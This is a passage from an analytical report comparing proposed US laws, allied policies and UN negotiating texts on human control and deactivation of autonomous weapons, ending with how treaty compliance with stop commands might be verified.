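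Gillibrand's bill has the best wording of these on stopping a weapon. Its phrase "practical ability" covers both the authority to stop a weapon and the means to do it, such as a working radio, which an officer with authority may lack. The bill also matches the decision-maker's authority to the risk of the operation, so not every decision has to go to a four-star officer. It explicitly covers AI that recommends targets for lethal operations, so it would apply to software like Maven.

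Kelly's bill has the most detailed rules on testing. The chief weapons tester would have to certify a weapon that can attack without supervision before the military fields it, and testers would have to try to defeat it with jamming and false signals. They would also retest it after any significant software update. The incident repository would be modeled on aviation safety reporting and include near misses, in which a weapon selected the wrong target but did not attack. These cases show a fault before anyone is hurt.

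The phrase "when appropriate given system design" weakens Kelly's bill, because designers who leave the radio out of a munition could argue that a stop command is inappropriate for that design. The bill also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when a system is jammed. If the control link is jammed, the operator can take control only through a second link that still works.

Coons and Reed's bill resolves the ambiguity in the "governable" principle by giving human operators the means of deactivation. The secretary can make an exception and approve a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if it is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes a somewhat different test, in which manual override is required until reliability is comparable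 to that of manned systems. The bill instead compares the weapon with other verified weapons under continuous supervision, which may themselves be autonomous.

Their bill also tries to specify "appropriate levels of human judgment" by sorting weapons into those that pose little or no risk to people if they fail and those that pose a moderate to high risk. But it does not state how much judgment a person must exercise at either level of risk.

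Slotkin's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), describes a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. The bill itself prohibits lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which might allow an attack that a supervisor could veto but did not authorise.

The secretary could waive Slotkin's rule for up to a year at a time, but only in extraordinary circumstances and if the weapon makes no more errors than trained people doing the same task in equivalent conditions. If trained people are wrong 5% of the time, 59 error-free trials would show with 95% confidence that the weapon does better. The trials are fairly easy to run, but it is much harder to establish how often soldiers make mistakes under jamming, at night, with civilians nearby.

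The bills would treat the munition that strikes fifty minutes after losing contact differently. Gillibrand's would ban it. Slotkin's would probably require a waiver, since nobody is supervising the attack. Coons and Reed would allow it only under their exception for unmonitored weapons, and Kelly's bill could allow it after certification. Under the HALO Act, its legality would depend on whether an operator can select a whole class of targets in advance.

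In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the bipartisan Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, Axios reported. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous weapons, with an exemption for missile defence. Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would protect well against one program confirming another's mistake, but it would not catch a source that people had misclassified years earlier, as they had in Minab.

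### The Senate committee's compromise

The text most likely to become law is in the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to Liang, the provisions largely follow the Coons and Reed bill and add substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted them into the base text. Slotkin had expected her own proposals to be included too and told NOTUS, "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement", as quoted in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

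The committee's text would require the military to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This means operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that enables manual control, enough data for the people monitoring the system, and records of target selection. The text would also write the directive's review process into law and create an incident repository. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text also bars lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

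Kelly's bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as an ability to understand, supervise, intervene and comply with the law. It does not require a named commander, although the term sounds like a rule about who answers for an attack. If the final text keeps his qualification about system design, a munition that nobody can recall might comply. Otherwise, the military would need a specific exception for such weapons.

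The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It gives the Pentagon more discretion, instructing it to update its policies and take many of the same issues into account. The House and Senate must agree on one text before anything becomes law, and in the summer of 2026 Liang considered final passage uncertain. Gillibrand's stricter bill had no cosponsors when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments. Until Congress enacts a statute, the directive is the main rule.

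### Slower weapons or weaker rules

Hegseth argued against more process when he announced the new command. Military Times quoted him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Two days earlier he had signed a memorandum on weapons that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that it calls for legal reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Delay can kill soldiers who have no defence against an attack drone.

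Repeated reviews could also make software less safe. Suppose a drone receives an update every three weeks, or about 17 a year, and one in four is different enough to need a new review. If each review takes 60 days, developers would wait about 240 days a year for approval. Some of the delayed updates may correct the faults that worry lawmakers. A statute would need a fast approval route for repairs that do not add new targets or missions.

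The shortage of testers may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Several of the proposals, including the Senate committee's, give major duties to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the office had to certify more weapons with far fewer people, it would either delay them or approve them with little scrutiny.

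These objections do not justify rejecting legislation altogether. The bills contain broad exceptions for defence, and some of the bills promote autonomy. The Coons and Reed bill would make it official policy to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy as far as practicable. González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, calls it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military from using AI.

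The argument for a statute is that the department writes, interprets and waives its own directive. In June the president ordered a rewrite within three months, without a vote in Congress. A deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews without outside approval, and Congress may not learn of it until the next annual report. Officials who feel pressure to field weapons quickly also decide whether the level of human judgement is "appropriate".

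A statute gives more protection if it cites a dated version of Pentagon policy. Slotkin's bill requires consistency with the directive as dated 25 January 2023, so a weaker rewrite would not lower the legal minimum. The HALO Act similarly refers to the AI principles as they stood on 1 January 2025. Coons and Reed instead cite several other Pentagon directives and add the words "or successor", so the department can revise the cited text by itself. However, citing a dated version also preserves its flaws, including the directive's undefined word "appropriate".

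A sensible law would cover the duties that do not depend on the state of the technology, such as telling Congress about every waiver within days, preserving records, naming the officer who authorises a launch and reporting near misses. None of these duties would slow a weapon in combat. The directive could then set technical standards, such as how quickly a stop command must work on each kind of weapon, because engineers will need to revise these standards more often than Congress passes laws.

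## NATO, national and United Nations rules

A statute passed by Congress would bind only American forces. Other countries follow their own policies or political commitments they share with allies. The text closest to becoming a treaty on autonomous weapons comes from United Nations talks in Geneva.

### Promises among allies and rivals

NATO defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations expert group, China described the weapons it would ban.

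| Text | On stopping a system | On responsibility | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles | Ability to take steps, such as deactivation, if a system shows unintended behaviour | Clear human responsibility | Political commitment by all members, 30 at the time |
| Political Declaration | Safeguards against failure, for example deactivation | Use within a responsible human chain of command | Not legally binding; more than 50 states, without China or Russia |
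| JSP 936 | Clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life | Human responsibility, with a senior officer for AI in each defence organisation | Internal policy of one ministry |
| Chinese paper | Ban on weapons that, among other traits, nobody can terminate | Acceptable weapons always stay under human control | Proposal by one state |

The NATO principles and the declaration mention deactivation only as an example, so a military could arguably satisfy either text with software that aborts its own attack. The Pentagon's 2020 principle, which both texts otherwise follow closely, explicitly calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. The first version of the declaration did too, but the revised version that other states endorsed has softer wording.

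Britain is reportedly reviewing whether humans must choose targets and may soon loosen its position. Other NATO countries are also debating whether to relax such constraints, according to Semafor. If Britain lets weapons choose targets, human control will depend more on supervision and on the limits people set before launch. The Ministry of Defence can make that change itself because JSP 936 is its own policy.

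China's paper lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they carry a lethal payload, operate without human control during the whole task, cannot be terminated once started, attack regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban covers almost nothing that a military would want to buy, and a developer could avoid it by adding a working off switch. The paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. A munition that loses its link forty minutes into a two-hour search fits neither description, because nobody can suspend it, but it does not attack indiscriminately or keep learning.

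In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible military AI. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, which affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign, even though the declaration is not legally binding, which suggests that concern about being legally bound isn't the only obstacle to agreement.

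### The control measures in the rolling text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. Between 2024 and 2026, an expert group met for 30 days in all under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who gave it a "rolling text" of possible rules to revise.

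The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (the initials stand for the expert group and its subject), combines prohibitions with restrictions. It prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For the rest, it holds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed and lists five measures that states should take to ensure it:

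- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics;
- make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- make sure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
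- make sure that people can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" give it self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The limits on targets, duration, area and engagements are the most useful of these for a weapon that may lose contact, because they can work without a radio link. But the text gives no numbers, so a commander could comply with a limit of ten minutes or ten days, provided they could still anticipate the effects. The limit on engagements applies to what a system undertakes autonomously, so it is unclear whether a swarm of fifty drones counts as one system or fifty.

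The rule on mission parameters prevents a munition from adding trucks to its list of targets on its own. The word "significantly" in the rule is difficult to apply. If a munition extends its own search from two hours to two hours and five minutes, the change is arguably minor, but a column of refugees might arrive in those five minutes.

A separate part of the December text, on accountability, provides that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. States must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. The text does not require a log of what the weapon sensed or did, so even a good investigation office could have nothing to examine after the munition explodes.

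### What the "and/or" permits

A weapon satisfies the deactivation measure if people can stop it, if it has one of the automatic mechanisms, or both. Replacing "and/or" with "or" would not change this, since "or" would still allow states to install both.

Consider four versions of the munition that loses its link at minute forty of a two-hour search.

| Safeguard on board | Meets the measure? | Can it still strike at minute ninety? |
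|---|---|---|
| Stop command by radio only | Yes, at least while the link works | Yes |
| Self-deactivation after two hours only | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | Yes |

The measure does not require the munition to hold fire when the link fails, so it makes no difference to the strike at minute ninety.

The phrase "in a timely manner" applies only to deactivation by people. The automatic mechanisms have no deadline or maximum failure rate, unlike those for scattered anti-personnel mines. If states also used the mines treaty's definition of self-deactivation, a small drone with a non-rechargeable battery might comply without any added mechanism.

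Allowing a choice is reasonable because requiring a stop command on every autonomous weapon would prohibit those meant to work out of radio contact, such as underwater weapons, and several military powers would reject that. Requiring a self-destruct mechanism on a ship's gun would make no sense. A more demanding rule could still allow for both kinds of weapon by requiring automatic limits on any weapon that may lose contact and a stop command wherever a link is feasible. It could also require commanders to decide before launch whether the attack may continue if the link fails.

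### From the July draft to the final report

UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a further rolling text dated 5 June, a draft final report dated 7 July and a revision dated 3 September. The July draft kept the deactivation measure. In Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty listed "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the components of human control that states should preserve.

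The July draft also required the functioning of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December version did not. But it no longer limited the weapons to military targets. The ICRC accepted the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, even though it lacked the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people and its proposed limit to objects that are military by nature. However, the ICRC warned that without such additions the text might do little more than restate existing law.

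The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records In den Bosch explaining his September revision to delegates. He had removed a paragraph that told states to refrain from making or acquiring weapons they could not use lawfully. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. He also replaced vague terms such as "substantially" with "material", but an engineer would still have to guess which changes to a mission are material.

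He also changed the accountability section to reflect states' different legal obligations. He cut one paragraph to its essence so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". This was probably the paragraph on investigating incidents, because only that paragraph told states what internal mechanisms to have.

Most of the first delegations to speak were ready to accept the revision. Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone" and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk. South Korea was prepared to accept it as it stood, and France reminded the others that the text was not a treaty.

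US and Russian diplomats still spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day and made further deletions, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics, and a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed session, and neither government responded to its questions.

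Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms much of this account and adds that the final version omits explainability, traceability, and references to design and development. The loss of traceability matters most for accountability because it was the closest the text came to requiring records. The report keeps its sections on people's responsibility for these weapons but gives investigators less help in finding out what happened.

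According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation had argued during the session that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, and that a system needs only enough of each to inform human judgment. This is a fair drafting point, since a literal requirement to explain a neural network's output might ban the software that distinguishes a tank from a bus. But it justifies adding "adequately" to the requirement, not deleting the requirement.

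The deactivation measure seems to have survived in some form, though the evidence is only indirect. In den Bosch did not mention it when he explained his changes, and neither Human Rights Watch nor the Washington Post lists it among the deletions. Most weapons could meet the measure without design changes, so it would not be surprising if nobody contested it.

Delegates also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" to apply to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If the text were unclear on this, a state could argue that software supervising other software is a kind of control.

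According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said before the group adopted the definition that it depends on a weapon's capabilities rather than its intended purpose. The definition also covers a weapon that selects individual objects itself within a category of targets its users have specified. The tank-hunting munition is therefore an autonomous weapon under the text, even though its commander chose tanks as the category.

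The same transcript records that Türkiye accepted the report with reservations. It did not want the text to create new obligations or become a step towards a binding treaty. It also read the references to control as not requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. That reading would permit a munition to attack under limits set at launch, but it doesn't specify how long such an attack may last.

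### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus and passed it to the convention's Seventh Review Conference. At a preparatory meeting in September, In den Bosch recommended that states endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Austria argued there that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. China hoped for "consensus-based negotiations" on a mutually acceptable mandate but gave little indication of which rules it would accept.

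Most states leaned towards Austria's view. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiating binding rules by early September, 70 of them parties to the convention. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations, but majority support was not enough under the consensus rule.

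The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, with a two-year mandate. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's Swiss president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

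At the previous Review Conference, in 2021, states agreed to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings, a mandate that Human Rights Watch called vague. The new mandate gives the group more time and a more definite product, an instrument instead of measures. But it does not settle whether that instrument will be binding, a question on which the 2021 talks also failed.

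Accounts differ slightly on who prevented a stronger result. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately dragged out the discussions, while the American delegation looked for a consensus statement. It also reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, while China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were prepared to support one. Blaming only Russia and the United States would therefore be too simple.

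A year earlier, France and Germany had joined 40 other parties in declaring themselves ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, in the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. Their positions can be reconciled with that declaration because the paper referred to "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding, so a state could sign it and still want a political declaration.

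Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch had already conceded in March that states would realistically miss that deadline (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

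Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Docherty points out that states can conclude treaties in as little as 15 months. But the states that build most of these weapons could stay out, and some European countries have recently left the landmine treaty over the threat from Russia. A treaty without the main producers might still influence customary law, as the 1907 convention on sea mines seems to have done, but it would not directly bind the armies that use the most drones.

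### What binding rules would change

In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The committee's first resolution on the subject, in 2023, received 164 votes in favour, with five against and eight abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

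The number of supporters has hardly changed in three years, but the request has become stronger. The 2023 resolution asked mainly for states' views and a report from the secretary-general. Voting for a resolution doesn't oblige a state to accept a treaty, which helps explain why 163 states could vote for the text while only about 100 asked for binding rules in Geneva, although the two bodies also have different memberships.

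In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. They are right that an indiscriminate attack is unlawful whether a person or a program picks the target. Russia adds that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. If so, a broad ban might leave armies with less accurate weapons.

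Supporters reply that existing law leaves too much to interpretation. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches". The ICRC wants prohibitions that go beyond existing law because it struggles to see how these weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. The United Nations human rights office worries that armed groups and criminals will acquire weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons.

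Making the expert group's whole text binding would change less than either side suggests. Many of its provisions repeat states' existing duties, and Türkiye accepted the "must" provisions on that understanding. A treaty would matter most for the operational measures. In the December version, states only "should" limit duration and area, prevent a system from changing its mission, and provide a means of deactivation. Replacing "should" with "must" would create new obligations for many states, and the meaning of "and/or" in the text would then matter more.

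### Checking a stop that exists in software

Any treaty that requires a stop command raises the question of how states could verify each other's compliance. The December text relies on national legal reviews and encourages only a voluntary exchange of practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye stated for the record that the final report should not require states to share source code or training data.

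States can count missiles from satellite images, but a drone's appearance may not show whether it obeys a stop order. The drone's owner also has a legitimate reason to keep the details of the command secret, because an enemy might use them to block or forge it.

Suppose a treaty let inspectors choose drones at random and watch the owner's crew stop them. The crew would use its own keys, so the inspectors would learn little about the encryption. If 100 of 2,000 drones lacked a working emergency stop, inspectors who picked 59 would have roughly a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only two lacked it, the chance would be about 6%.

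But a state that wanted to cheat could wait until the inspectors left and install different software on all 2,000 drones, rather than hide a few bad ones among the good. The software could also behave differently during an inspection, so that a drone obeyed stop orders on a training ground but ignored them once it crossed a front line. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution to the legal level only while the test was running.

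Hashes, the short strings that reveal whether data have changed, could help with the first problem. The owner would give inspectors a hash of the approved software, and they would later check, without reading any code, whether randomly chosen drones still produced it. They would need a trustworthy way to measure what each drone was running, since a drone could be programmed to report the expected hash regardless. Every update would require a new hash and another demonstration. A matching hash would not rule out a hidden combat mode in the approved software. Inspectors could look for one only by examining the code, which Türkiye and probably many others would refuse to allow.

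A separate stop receiver that physically interrupts the warhead's arming circuit would be easier to check. Inspectors could trace the wires and see the circuit open when the crew sent the order, without learning how the drone recognises targets. They could then seal the receiver so that any removal or bypass would show. Test ranges use much the same design for flight termination. It would suit large aircraft and boats that stay in service for years, but would be far less practical for cheap drones that workshops build by the thousand and soldiers use within weeks.

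States also have more reason to comply with some parts of the rule than others. A reliable stop command protects their own troops from a malfunction, so many would install one even without inspections. They have much more reason to cheat on a requirement that a weapon hold fire when it loses its link, because an enemy could then stop it from firing by jamming the link. Verification would be most important for this requirement but also most difficult, because inspectors would have to show what the software does in combat without a link.

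Investigators can sometimes prove from wreckage, without the owner's cooperation, that a drone could not have received a radio stop command. The Russian drones that Ukrainian officials examined in July, for example, had no antenna or other receiver. Finding a receiver would not prove that it worked. Under the December wording, the lack of a receiver would not be enough to show a breach, because the owner could answer that the drone had a self-destruct mechanism or a battery that would eventually run out.
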